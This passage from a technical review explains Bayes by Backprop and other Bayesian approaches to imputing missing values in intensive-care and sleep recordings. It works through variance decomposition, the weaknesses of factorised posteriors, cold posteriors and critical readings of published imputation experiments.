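KL[q(W | θ) ‖ p(W | D)] = E_q[log q(W | θ) − log p(W) − log p(D | W)] + log p(D)

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so training can ignore it and minimise the rest:

Loss(θ) = −E_q[log p(D | W)] + KL[q(W | θ) ‖ p(W)]

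The first part is the expected error over draws of the weights. If the missing value has Gaussian noise with a fixed variance *s*², this part equals the average squared error divided by 2*s*², plus a constant. The second part penalises distance from the prior.

For one weight with a prior of mean 0 and SD 1, the penalty is −log σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.93, and widening σ to 0.5 lowers it to 0.44. Wider distributions also make the network's estimates vary more from draw to draw, which usually raises the expected error. Training therefore keeps σ small for the weights that accuracy depends on, while the distributions of the other weights move back towards the prior.

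The remaining difficulty is how to adjust μ and σ when the loss depends on random draws. Bayes by Backprop separates the randomness from the parameters, a technique called reparameterisation:

1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and SD 1.
2. Set the weight to *w* = μ + σε, where σ = log(1 + exp ρ). The network learns ρ, which can be any number, and the formula keeps σ positive.
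3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back through a network, to find how the loss changes with each *w*.
5. Convert the result into changes in μ and ρ, and update both.

For example, if μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and ε = −1.2, the weight *w* is 0.38. Raising μ raises *w* by the same amount, while raising σ by that amount lowers *w* by 1.2 times as much. If backpropagation shows that a smaller *w* would reduce the error, this draw pushes μ down and σ up. Other draws of ε will push σ down, and the average push over many steps determines how wide the distribution becomes.

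### Recurrent imputers and their cost

A recurrent imputer uses the same weights at every hour. In *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) derive from the loss that one draw of the weights should stay fixed for the whole sequence, and that the KL penalty should count once per weight, regardless of the sequence's length. Drawing new weights every hour would produce a record that no single network would have filled in. Developers who train on small batches of records also have to divide the penalty among the batches so that it counts only once per pass through the data.

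Guo and colleagues built Bayes by Backprop into an imputer that also predicts death. The weights of the recurrent layer and those that compute the filled values all have distributions. They add the imputation error on measured values and the error in predicting death to the Bayes by Backprop loss. That loss already contains the error in predicting death, so their published formula counts it twice. The formula also has no noise variance to set the scale of the imputation error. The spread of the learned weights therefore depends partly on the relative scale of the loss terms, as well as on the data and the prior.

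After training, the imputer repeatedly draws a set of weights and fills in the record's missing values with a forward pass. The spread of the results approximates the predictive distribution.

The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one. In Blundell and colleagues' experiments, a training step took about twice as long as with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The extra memory can be temporary, because weights whose σ is large relative to μ contribute little and can be removed. When they removed 95% of the 2.4 million weights in a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

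The repeated passes require more computation. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used 50 passes per image, which often made their networks about 50 times slower. Hourly hospital records are much smaller than images, so the slowdown may matter less at the bedside, but training can still take a lot of computation. Kulkarni and Chandra limited their fully Bayesian version of CATSI to 500 samples because of its computing demands, but could use 2,000 for a version with ordinary fixed weights in its LSTM.

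### Two sources of variance

Each draw of the weights gives a mean for the missing value, μ(W), and a noise variance, s²(W). For fixed weights, the average of *x*² is s²(W) + μ(W)². Averaging over the weights and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

Var(*x* | *o*, D) = E[s²(W)] + E[μ(W)²] − (E[μ(W)])² = E[s²(W)] + Var[μ(W)]

This is the law of total variance. The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the missing value that would remain even if the model were right. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights.

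Suppose four draws of the weights give estimates of 58, 66, 70 and 74 mmHg for a missing mean blood pressure, each with a noise SD of 6. The average estimate is 67. The four estimates differ from it by −9, −1, 3 and 7, so the epistemic variance is (81 + 1 + 9 + 49)/4 = 35. The aleatoric variance is 6² = 36. The total variance is therefore 71, and the SD is about 8.4 mmHg.

Many intensive-care units aim to keep mean pressure at 65 mmHg or above. The point estimate of 67 is above that target, but under a Gaussian with a mean of 67 and an SD of 8.4, there is about a 40% chance that the true pressure is below 65. The table shows how this probability changes if the imputer includes only one source of uncertainty.

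| | Noise only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 36 | 35 | 71 |
| SD (mmHg) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Chance of a pressure below 65 | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Chance of a pressure below 55 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 7.7% |

Leaving out one source of uncertainty makes little difference near the middle of the distribution, but it cuts the estimated chance of a dangerously low pressure by more than two thirds. Averaging the four draws' Gaussians, instead of fitting one Gaussian to all of them, gives a 40% chance of a pressure below 65 and a 9% chance of one below 55.

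Four draws illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to estimate the variance reliably. The calculation above divides by the number of draws, as Kendall and Gal's formula does. Dividing by one less, the usual correction for small samples, would raise the epistemic variance from 35 to 47. With 50 draws, the correction would raise the variance by only 2%.

More training records from similar patients would reduce the 35. The 36 would remain unless the imputer received new information about each patient, such as the doses of drugs that affect blood pressure. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

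Kendall and Gal tested the distinction on networks that estimate distance from photographs. They trained on a quarter, a half and all of one dataset and tested on new images of the same kind. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On images from a different dataset, the epistemic variance of the network trained on all the data rose from 2.78 to 4.87, but the aleatoric variance did not. The output of a network that estimates only aleatoric variance may therefore not show that an input is unlike the training data.

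### What the posterior adds

For an imputer, the main gain is a warning about unusual patients. Blundell and colleagues showed this by fitting a noisy curve with no data on either side. In those empty regions, an ordinary network that also estimated its own noise settled on one curve and reduced its variance to zero. With Bayes by Backprop, the intervals widened there because many different curves fit the existing points. The one-weight imputer's intervals also widen for a heart rate 60 beats above average.

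The KL penalty also discourages overfitting. Fortunato and colleagues note that, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it acts as weight decay whose strength is set automatically during training. On MNIST, Blundell and colleagues found that the error of ordinary networks rose slightly with size, from 1.83% with 400 units per layer to 1.88% with 1,200. With Bayes by Backprop and a well-chosen prior, the error fell from 1.36% to 1.32% for the same increase in size. Reducing overfitting can improve an imputer's estimates even if nobody uses its uncertainty, so better accuracy alone is not evidence that the stated variances are right.

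Repeated draws also produce complete records that a downstream model can use one at a time. Because each draw keeps the same weights for the whole stay, a network that estimates blood pressure too high at hour 2 will often do so at hour 3. Separate error bars for each hour would not show that these errors are correlated. The four estimates of 58, 66, 70 and 74 are still conditional means, so the imputer has to add random noise with an SD of 6 to each to make the filled values vary as much as real ones. In a long gap, the noise in neighbouring hours should also be correlated.

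### What the posterior leaves out

The spread of the draws does not include the noise. Guo and colleagues' imputer, for example, has distributions over its weights but no output for the noise variance, and they use the variance of the repeated fills to measure reliability. In the blood-pressure example, an imputer of this kind would output a variance of 35 instead of 71. Its 95% interval would be 67 ± 11.6 mmHg instead of 67 ± 16.5, and would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. More training data would make the coverage worse, since the draws would converge while the noise stayed the same.

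The remedy is to give the network a second output, the noise variance *s*², and train it with a loss that Kendall and Gal describe:

(*x* − μ)² / (2*s*²) + ½ log *s*²

A large *s* reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. For an error of 12 mmHg, the loss is 3.79 with *s* = 6, 2.98 with *s* = 12 and 3.30 with *s* = 24. The loss is lowest when *s* equals the size of the error. The error isn't available when the network chooses *s*, so the network learns the typical size of the errors for each kind of input. This takes no uncertainty labels, only the hidden measured values on which the imputer already trains.

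A posterior over the weights does not protect against bias from data that are missing not at random (MNAR). In the earlier lactate example, 30 of 60 tested patients had high lactate, but perhaps only five of the 40 untested patients did. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the share with high lactate has a mean of 50% and an SD of about 6 percentage points. With 6,000 tested patients and the same proportions, the SD shrinks to 0.6 points and the epistemic variance almost vanishes, but the estimate is still 50% when the true share among the untested is 12.5%. Guo and colleagues leave MNAR gaps to future work.

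The posterior also covers only the networks that the chosen architecture can represent. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) classifies uncertainty about the weights as "approximation uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about which model within the chosen family is best. This does not include uncertainty about whether the family contains a good model. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) states that the weights reveal epistemic uncertainty only if the architecture is correct.

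GRU-D's decay formula would keep the invented patient's missing lactate between 1.8 and 2.0 in every draw, even with a full posterior over the decay parameters. The draws would agree closely, but only because they share this restriction.

The shape of the output distribution can also be wrong. For the 100 patients whose lactate was either 1.5 or 6.0, more data would only make the draws converge on a single Gaussian centred on 2.4. The model would need an output distribution with two peaks to represent both possibilities.

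### Why independent weights can misstate the variance

The limits above would apply even to an exact posterior. Bayes by Backprop adds further errors because it treats the weights as independent.

Consider an imputer that estimates blood pressure as *w*₁ times heart rate plus *w*₂ times breathing rate, with both inputs measured in SDs from their averages. In most training patients, the two rates rise and fall together. The data then fix the sum of the weights quite precisely but reveal little about their difference. Suppose that in the true posterior each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The factorised Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from this posterior has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each weight, and no correlation. The two posteriors give these epistemic variances:

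| Patient | True posterior | Factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates one SD above average | 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Heart rate one SD above, breathing rate one SD below | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 0.38 |

The factorised Gaussian assigns both patients the same variance, which is nearly twice the correct value for the ordinary patient and a tenth of the correct value for the unusual one. The variance therefore can't show which patient's estimate is less reliable.

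Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Take two points *p* and *q* on a line through the origin, which represents the average patient if the inputs are standardised. At any point *r* between them that is closer to the origin than both, a factorised Gaussian must satisfy

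Var[f(*r*)] ≤ Var[f(*p*)] + Var[f(*q*)]

where f is the network's output. The bound also holds on certain other lines. If *p* and *q* lie in two large groups of training patients and the variance is 1 at each, it can't exceed 2 anywhere on that stretch between them, even if the training data include nobody there.

This is because, with independent output weights, the output variance is a sum in which each unit contributes its squared output times the variance of its weight. As a function of the input, each contribution is flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves can't rise to a peak between two low points. Variations in correlated weights could cancel near the data and not further away, but the factorised Gaussian leaves out the correlations. Uncertainty in the first layer's weights adds a second contribution, which has a similar bound.

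To check that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared it with two much more accurate references: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a slow method that draws samples from the true posterior) and the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. On data with two clusters, both references gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while the factorised Gaussian gave about the same uncertainty in both places.

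This error can make decisions worse than ignoring uncertainty. On data from ship propulsion systems, Foong and colleagues chose 50 new training points for each method by repeatedly taking the one with the highest predicted variance. Compared with choosing points at random, this reduced the final error from 0.12 to 0.04 with the infinitely wide network. With a one-layer factorised Gaussian, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, because the method ignored whole clusters of data near the centre.

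Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that factorised posteriors did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on test points between groups of training points. An imputer's developers could run a similar test by leaving a middle group of patients out of training, such as those with moderately low blood pressure, and checking whether the stated variance rises for them.

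### Does depth solve the problem?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the restriction to independent weights matters much less in deep networks. They prove that a deep network with independent weights can produce a similar range of functions to a shallower network with correlated weights, because several layers of independent weights, multiplied together, can act like one layer of correlated ones.

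Foong and colleagues agree that depth removes the theoretical barrier. They prove that a factorised Gaussian over a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But training may not find such a solution. In their experiments, the SD between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started training from weights that already gave a suitable rise in variance between the clusters, minimising the loss removed it, which suggests that the loss itself is partly responsible.

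*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable example, in which a three-layer factorised network showed significant uncertainty between the clusters of a synthetic dataset, while a one-layer network showed little. The three-layer network still showed less uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the experiment included a search over weightings of the prior against the data to find a good balance.

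The two sides also measure different things. Farquhar and colleagues judge the approximation partly by accuracy on image classification, while Foong and colleagues compare its variances with those of the exact posterior. The comparison of variances is more relevant to an imputer meant to flag doubtful values. It shows that depth makes good variances possible but does not ensure them.

### Sensitivity to the prior

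Few developers can say in advance what value a single weight is likely to have, so they usually choose a prior for convenience, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. In Blundell and colleagues' MNIST experiments, networks with a plain Gaussian prior had error rates between 1.82% and 2.04%, no better than ordinary networks. A mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, which keeps many weights near zero but allows a few large ones, lowered the error rates to between 1.32% and 1.36%. Learning the prior from the data during training worsened the results, because the prior adapted quickly to the poor initial weights and then kept the network near them.

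A prior that looks reasonable for each weight can imply absurd outputs for the whole network. Foong and colleagues consider a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a prior SD of 1 for every weight. Before any training, the network's output at the origin has an SD of about 1,000. If an imputer expresses blood pressure in units of the population SD, and that SD is 15 mmHg, errors of 15,000 mmHg are typical under this prior. The standard correction divides each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer.

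The shape of the prior may matter less than its scale. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared four common shapes, from the Gaussian to ones that allow far more extreme weights, on three image datasets. Across seven approximate methods, including Bayes by Backprop, the shape made little difference to accuracy or calibration, but the choice of method made a large difference. They kept the priors' settings fixed, so their result doesn't conflict with the large effect that Blundell and colleagues found after tuning theirs.

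### The cold posterior effect

If the prior, the likelihood and the approximation were all sound, the posterior should give the best predictions without further adjustment. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did not. They raised the posterior to a power controlled by a temperature T:

p_T(W | D) ∝ [p(D | W) p(W)]^(1/T)

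A temperature T of 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower T gives a narrower, or "cold", one. On a standard image-classification task, the posterior at T = 1 did worse than a single ordinary network, and results improved markedly below T = 1/10. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Setting T to 1/10 is like training on ten copies of every record with a correspondingly sharper prior, so the resulting posterior reflects far more evidence than the data contain.

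Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had cooled their posteriors, some by accident. Researchers using variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop usually do this by multiplying the KL penalty by a factor below 1, and published values ranged from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. Counting the prediction error twice, as in Guo and colleagues' formula, also shifts the balance away from the prior. In the 67 mmHg example, if the epistemic variance shrank in proportion to the temperature, cooling to T = 1/10 would reduce it from 35 to 3.5 and the total SD from 8.4 to 6.3. Anyone who reads an imputer's uncertainty as a Bayesian posterior therefore needs to know whether its developers adjusted the temperature.

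Researchers have proposed several explanations. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, and finds that near-optimal results don't require a cold posterior. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attribute it to priors that often imply far more labelling errors than carefully checked image datasets contain, a mismatch that a lower temperature partly corrects. Clinical measurements are noisier than those labels, so on this account cooling should help an imputer less. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) interprets the effect as a sign of underfitting and shows that a cold posterior can be a proper Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so on this view tuning T is a way to find a better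 model.

The most direct evidence on Bayes by Backprop comes from Cheng and colleagues (November 2026), who used no data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain their results. Bayes by Backprop and a newer method that also uses a factorised Gaussian still improved clearly at low temperatures, but they were the weakest of the seven methods even at their best settings. Methods that train several networks together and push them to differ were more accurate and depended less on temperature. This suggests that the approximation to the posterior is one cause of the improvement at low temperatures, although the experiments covered only image classification and the search for good settings was limited.

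Cooling may work by compensating for variances that the factorised Gaussian has made too large, an explanation that Cheng and colleagues take from *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). In the two-weight imputer, lowering the temperature T to about 0.5 would reduce the ordinary patient's variance from 0.38 to the correct 0.2. But it would also reduce the unusual patient's variance to 0.2, when the correct figure is 3.8. If developers tune the temperature on a validation set made up mostly of ordinary patients, the average result can improve while the warning for unusual patients gets weaker.

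## What experiments with Bayesian imputers found

A posterior over an imputer's weights could make its fills more accurate, by limiting overfitting and averaging out the errors of individual draws, and the variance of each fill could indicate how far to trust it. Researchers can test accuracy by training the same network with and without a posterior and comparing the errors on hidden values. To test the variance, they have to compare it with those errors, for example by counting how often a 95% interval contains the hidden value. Most published evidence concerns accuracy, where the gains are small.

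### Small gains on intensive-care records

Guo and colleagues used 4,000 stays with 35 variables from PhysioNet 2012 and 14,681 stays with 12 variables from MIMIC-III. They hid 10% of the known values in each stay to measure imputation error, and kept 20% of the stays to test predictions of death. They mainly compared their model with RITS, a version of BRITS that has ordinary weights and runs in only one direction. They also tested a Bayesian recurrent network that fills every gap with zero, the average value in standardised data.

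| Dataset | Model | MAE | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | Bayesian network with zero fills | 0.708 | 0.811 | 0.515 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | RITS | 0.296 | 0.834 | 0.532 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Bayesian imputer | 0.282 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
| MIMIC-III | Bayesian network with zero fills | 0.503 | 0.775 | 0.422 |
| MIMIC-III | RITS | 0.151 | 0.805 | 0.432 |
| MIMIC-III | Bayesian imputer | 0.148 | 0.815 | 0.465 |

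The Bayesian imputer did best on every measure, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from learning to fill the gaps instead of using zeros. Compared with zero fills, RITS reduced the error by 58% on PhysioNet 2012 and the Bayesian imputer reduced it by 60%. On MIMIC-III, the reductions were 70% and 71%. Even with Bayesian weights, the zero-filling network predicted death less well than RITS on both datasets.

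The remaining difference may not be due to the posterior alone. The Bayesian imputer computes its fills with a multilayer network, while Cao and colleagues' original RITS uses linear layers. The baselines also didn't include RITS with carefully tuned weight decay or dropout, which also limit overfitting. Running the network in both directions seems to help at least as much as the posterior, since the full bidirectional model, BRITS, had an error of 0.278 on PhysioNet 2012 with ordinary weights.

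The results also lack any measure of how much they would vary between training runs or test sets. The PhysioNet test set had 800 stays. If one in seven of these patients died, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.85 would be about 0.024, not much less than the 0.032 difference between the two models. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise than this, but the comparison still relies on a single split.

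Guo and colleagues hid a random 10% of the known values, whatever the patient's condition, which produces gaps that are missing completely at random (MCAR). They describe these gaps as missing at random (MAR) and leave MCAR to future work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the imputer copes with gaps that depend on recorded data, such as a lactate test skipped because the patient's blood pressure was stable. When the researchers hid more values, the Bayesian imputer's lead over RITS grew, as regularisation would produce, since a network with less data overfits more easily.

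The published loss function counts the prediction error twice, which makes it harder to tell what kind of posterior the imputer learned. Taken literally, the formula gives the prior half its proper weight relative to the prediction of death. But the published formulas can't match the code exactly. The imputation error appears as a plain difference between true and filled values, with no square or absolute value, so a network could reduce it without limit by overestimating every value. The double counting may also be a notation error.

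### A variance that ranks errors

Guo and colleagues also examined whether hidden values with a higher variance across repeated fills had larger errors. When they left out the 40% with the highest variance, the average error fell. Variables with a high variance, such as weight, height and inspired oxygen, also tended to have large errors.

The variance therefore ranks errors to some extent, which helps in choosing which fills to discard. *Impute With Confidence* (2025) uses the spread from dropout this way, filling a value only when its spread is below a chosen threshold. But an imputer can rank its errors correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose three blood-pressure fills are wrong by 3, 6 and 12 mmHg, and the imputer gives them standard deviations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 mmHg. The ranking is perfect, but every error is ten standard deviations, so the 95% intervals would miss all three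 true values. Guo and colleagues did not report how often their intervals contained the hidden values.

Some of the ranking could also come from simpler information. If weight is always hard to estimate and heart rate is easy, a fixed list of each variable's average error would rank many fills correctly. The time since the last measurement would also help. To show that the posterior adds information beyond these, researchers would have to test whether the variance still predicts errors among fills of the same variable after gaps of the same length.

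### Sleep signals in windows of a few seconds

Kulkarni and Chandra added Bayes by Backprop to CATSI and used overnight sleep recordings from 30 patients, 20 for training and ten for testing. The 12 signals, recorded 200 times a second, included brain waves, eye movements, chin-muscle activity, breathing movements and the heart's electrical activity. The fully Bayesian version, Bayes-CATSI, used only 2.5 seconds of data per patient (500 samples), and the partly Bayesian version used ten seconds.

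They hid single samples and runs of two to five, and measured the root mean squared error as a share of each signal's range. According to their summary, Bayes-CATSI beat CATSI by 9.57% on single missing samples, while the partly Bayesian version lost to CATSI by 3.76%. On runs of two and four missing samples, CATSI beat Bayes-CATSI by 7.37% and 9.75%. But most of these summary figures do not match the errors for individual signals in the same tables. The table below compares the published differences with those obtained by averaging the 12 signals. A plus sign means the Bayesian version had the lower error.

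| Missing samples in a row | Fully Bayesian, published | Fully Bayesian, recalculated | Partly Bayesian, published | Partly Bayesian, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.57% | +3.6% | −3.76% | −3.8% |
| 2 | −7.37% | −4.6% | −12.73% | −5.4% |
| 3 | +0.24% | −7.2% | +1.05% | −0.4% |
| 4 | −9.75% | −2.8% | +7.29% | −1.9% |
| 5 | +0.05% | +1.1% | +1.58% | +1.0% |

After recalculation, the lead on isolated gaps falls to 3.6%, and the Bayesian versions win only three of the ten comparisons. Even the 3.6% lead could be due to lucky starting weights. When Kulkarni and Chandra trained CATSI 30 times from different starting weights, the standard deviation of its error between runs was 0.018 to 0.035, depending on the signal. The average difference between CATSI and Bayes-CATSI was only 0.008. For Bayes-CATSI, they took 30 draws from its posterior instead of retraining it from different starting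 weights.

The errors of those 30 draws had a standard deviation of only about 0.001 or less. Kulkarni and Chandra interpret this as a sign that the Bayesian model reduces uncertainty. But the spread across retrained networks measures how much the result depends on where training starts, while the spread across draws measures variation around a single trained solution. If separately trained networks differ dozens of times more than draws from the posterior, the posterior may omit much of the uncertainty about the weights. The comparison doesn't prove this, because two draws can have the same overall error and still disagree about individual values.

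The study also doesn't measure coverage. Kulkarni and Chandra plotted the 5th and 95th percentiles of the draws for one patient's chin-muscle signal and observed that they lay close to the imputed values, which shows that the draws agreed with one another. But the 26 gaps in the plot were already in the original recording, so the true values are unknown and the plot can't show whether the intervals contained them.

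These signals differ greatly from laboratory results. The longest hidden run lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas the median gap between laboratory measurements in the PhysioNet 2019 data was five hours. A sleep recorder also takes samples on a fixed schedule, while blood is tested only when a doctor decides to test it. In addition, 2.5 seconds of signal provides little information for CATSI's context vector, which summarizes the patient.

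Even for sleep signals, Kulkarni and Chandra did not compare CATSI or Bayes-CATSI with any simple rule, such as carrying the last value forward. If a breath lasts four seconds and the chest moves smoothly, the chest signal changes by at most about 0.4% of its range in five milliseconds, so that rule should fill an isolated gap almost perfectly, apart from noise. Both models had errors of about a quarter of the range on this signal. The study shows that Bayes by Backprop can run inside CATSI, but it is weak evidence that the posterior improves accuracy and no evidence that its intervals are reliable.

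### A deeper network, with and without a posterior

Qian and colleagues provide a better test of accuracy because they trained both a shallow and a deep network with and without Bayesian weights. The shallow network is BRITS. The deep one, DEARI (Deep Attention Recurrent Imputation), stacks several BRITS layers and adds self-attention. Each layer has about 2.1 million parameters, 92% of them in the attention components.

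The extra parameters in the Bayesian layers make training more likely to settle on a poor solution. Qian and colleagues therefore freeze these layers for part of the training, so that the model behaves like an ordinary network, and unfreeze them at regular intervals to explore other weights. After training, they generate ten sets of imputed values.

They tested the models on two extracts from MIMIC-III and on data from eICU, PhysioNet 2012, air-quality monitors and road traffic. In each dataset they hid 5%, 10% or 20% of the measured values, which gives 18 comparisons. These are the mean absolute errors on PhysioNet 2012 with 10% hidden:

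| | Ordinary weights | Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|
| BRITS | 0.2564 | 0.2521 |
| DEARI, three layers | 0.2412 | 0.2415 |

Replacing BRITS with DEARI reduced the error by 5.9%. The posterior reduced the error of BRITS by 1.7% and barely changed that of DEARI. The choice of recurrent unit mattered more than the posterior. The BRITS in the table uses gated recurrent units, and a version with LSTM units had an error of 0.2629.

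The other datasets show a similar pattern. Bayesian BRITS was more accurate than the ordinary version with gated recurrent units in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although its advantage on the clinical data was never more than 2.8%. Bayesian DEARI was more accurate than ordinary DEARI in nine comparisons and less accurate in the other nine, although Qian and colleagues state in their abstract that the Bayesian version outperforms the ordinary one. On the clinical datasets alone, each version of DEARI was more accurate in six comparisons.

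The consistent gain for BRITS probably comes from regularisation, averaging several draws, or both, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. If regularisation were the main cause, one would expect DEARI to benefit more, since it has many more weights and so can overfit more easily. It is unclear why DEARI did not benefit more.

Further tests on PhysioNet 2012 suggest that DEARI's accuracy comes mainly from attention and depth. Stacking ordinary BRITS layers helped only slightly, while a ten-layer DEARI reduced the error to 0.2375. Qian and colleagues also tried deep metric learning, which trains the network to represent similar records similarly, but its benefit became negligible in deep models. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from attention.

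They give much less evidence on uncertainty. They plot one example in which the band around the estimates follows the changes in the signal and narrows near measurements. The band has the right general shape, but a rule based only on the time to the nearest measurement would also produce that shape. They report no coverage and leave a full study of downstream prediction to future work. The freezing schedule could also affect the band's width, because while a layer is frozen, the standard deviations of its weights have no effect on the output and the data cannot correct them.

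### Later Bayesian imputers

Later work has used Bayesian weights for other purposes. Guo, Jun Poh and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Continual Imputation and Prediction For Irregularly Sampled Time Series Data*, trained a Bayesian LSTM on a sequence of clinical tasks, aiming to learn each new task without forgetting the earlier ones. In principle, Bayesian weights suit this problem because the posterior from one task can serve as the prior for the next, so the weights that earlier data determined most precisely change least. Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, proposed a general way to make recurrent networks Bayesian, but tested it on physical equations and molecules, not on gaps in clinical data.

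The most direct recent test of weight uncertainty in an imputer uses tabular data instead of time series. *Missingness-aware Data Imputation via AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling* (Liu, 2026) presents MissBGM, which has two networks. One generates the values in a record from a few hidden variables, with a mean and a noise variance for each value. The other estimates how likely each value is to be missing, given the completed record. MissBGM fills a gap by drawing many samples of the hidden variables and the missing values, normally with the network weights fixed. Liu also tested a version that gives the weights distributions. The table shows the root mean squared error on simulated data.

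| Training records | Fixed weights | Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.620 | 1.632 |
| 1,000 | 1.568 | 1.570 |
| 5,000 | 1.599 | 1.592 |
| 10,000 | 1.562 | 1.564 |

The differences were all below 1%, and Bayesian weights were better in only one case. Bayesian weights did worst with 500 records, where uncertainty about the weights should matter most. These errors measure only the accuracy of the imputed values, so Bayesian weights might still have improved the intervals.

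Because the data were simulated, Liu could calculate the correct distribution of each missing value and compare it with MissBGM's. The correct 95% intervals were 1.54 units wide on average, while MissBGM's were 2.62, about 70% too wide. An imputer can therefore overstate its uncertainty as well as understate it. Researchers who test an imputer by hiding known values in real records would detect this only if they measured both the coverage and the width of its intervals.

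MissBGM also tries to handle values that are missing not at random (MNAR), which a posterior over the weights can't correct for. It uses a network that models why values are missing. Liu hid large values more often than small ones in four real datasets and varied how strongly this network influenced the imputed values. Bayes' rule gives the network a weight of 1, but at that weight, errors on all four datasets were higher than when MissBGM ignored the pattern of missing values. At a weight of 0.01, errors were lower than when it ignored the pattern on three of the four datasets.

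Some researchers use Bayesian models that have no neural network weights. *Integrative analysis and imputation of multiple data streams via deep Gaussian processes* applies one to critical-care data, and includes a warning that variational inference may miss important aspects of posterior uncertainty. In *LUME-DBN*, Pirola, Stella and Grzegorczyk (2025) use linear equations in which each variable depends on other variables an hour (or one time step) earlier. Their algorithm repeatedly samples which variables affect which, the strength of each effect, and the missing values, so uncertainty about the missing values makes the estimated effects more uncertain.

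The linear equations give each missing value a Gaussian distribution with an exact formula once the effects are fixed. Suppose a patient's blood pressure, measured as a deviation from average, equals 0.9 times its value an hour earlier plus noise with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. If the pressure was 10 below average before a one-hour gap and 14 below after it, the missing value has

variance = 36 / (1 + 0.9²) = 19.9

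mean = 0.9 × (−10 − 14) / (1 + 0.9²) = −11.9

The later measurement reduces the variance from 36 to about 20. This variance includes measurement noise, unlike the spread of imputed values from a Bayesian network without a noise output. Repeating the calculation with different sampled effects also accounts for uncertainty about the model.

Pirola and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated networks of ten variables, with 10% to 40% of values removed at random. They compared it with MICE, a standard method that estimates each incomplete variable from the others in turn, and with a version of MICE adapted to time series. When more than 10% of values were missing, their method recovered the connections between variables significantly better than both. The results do not show how accurate the filled values or their intervals were. The method assumes that values are missing at random, so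 before applying it to PhysioNet 2012, they filtered the data to avoid gaps caused by the patients' condition.

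## Other ways to obtain a distribution for a missing value

A Bayesian imputer obtains its distribution by drawing network weights at random. Other imputers draw regression coefficients, switch off random parts of a network, or draw whole curves, hidden states or noise. The choice of what to draw determines which errors can show up in the spread of the imputed values, and how much computation it takes to impute each patient's data.

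### Multiple imputation by chained equations

Statisticians drew model parameters at random to fill gaps long before Bayesian neural networks became practical. In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, they complete the same dataset several times with different random draws, analyse each copy separately and pool the results. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, reviews two main ways to generate the draws: a joint model of all the variables, and chained equations (MICE), which give each incomplete variable its own regression. If lactate and blood pressure both have gaps and heart rate is complete, chained equations work like this:

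1. Fill every gap with a rough value, such as the variable's mean.
2. Fit a regression that predicts lactate from blood pressure and heart rate, using only the records with a measured lactate.
3. Draw a set of regression coefficients and a noise variance from their posterior.
4. Fill each missing lactate with the prediction from the drawn coefficients plus random noise.
5. Do the same for blood pressure, using the new lactate values as inputs.
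6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the distribution of the fills stops changing, and keep the completed dataset.
7. Run the whole procedure again with new random draws until there are *m* completed datasets.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain and Milani, 2025) notes that each variable can have a suitable type of regression, but that the separate regressions may not form one coherent joint distribution. The method also assumes that values are missing at random (MAR). In its usual form, it treats every hour as an unrelated record, so a developer who wants it to use the order of events has to add earlier measurements as inputs.

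Rubin's rules pool the results. If the *i*-th completed dataset gives an estimate Qᵢ with variance Uᵢ, then

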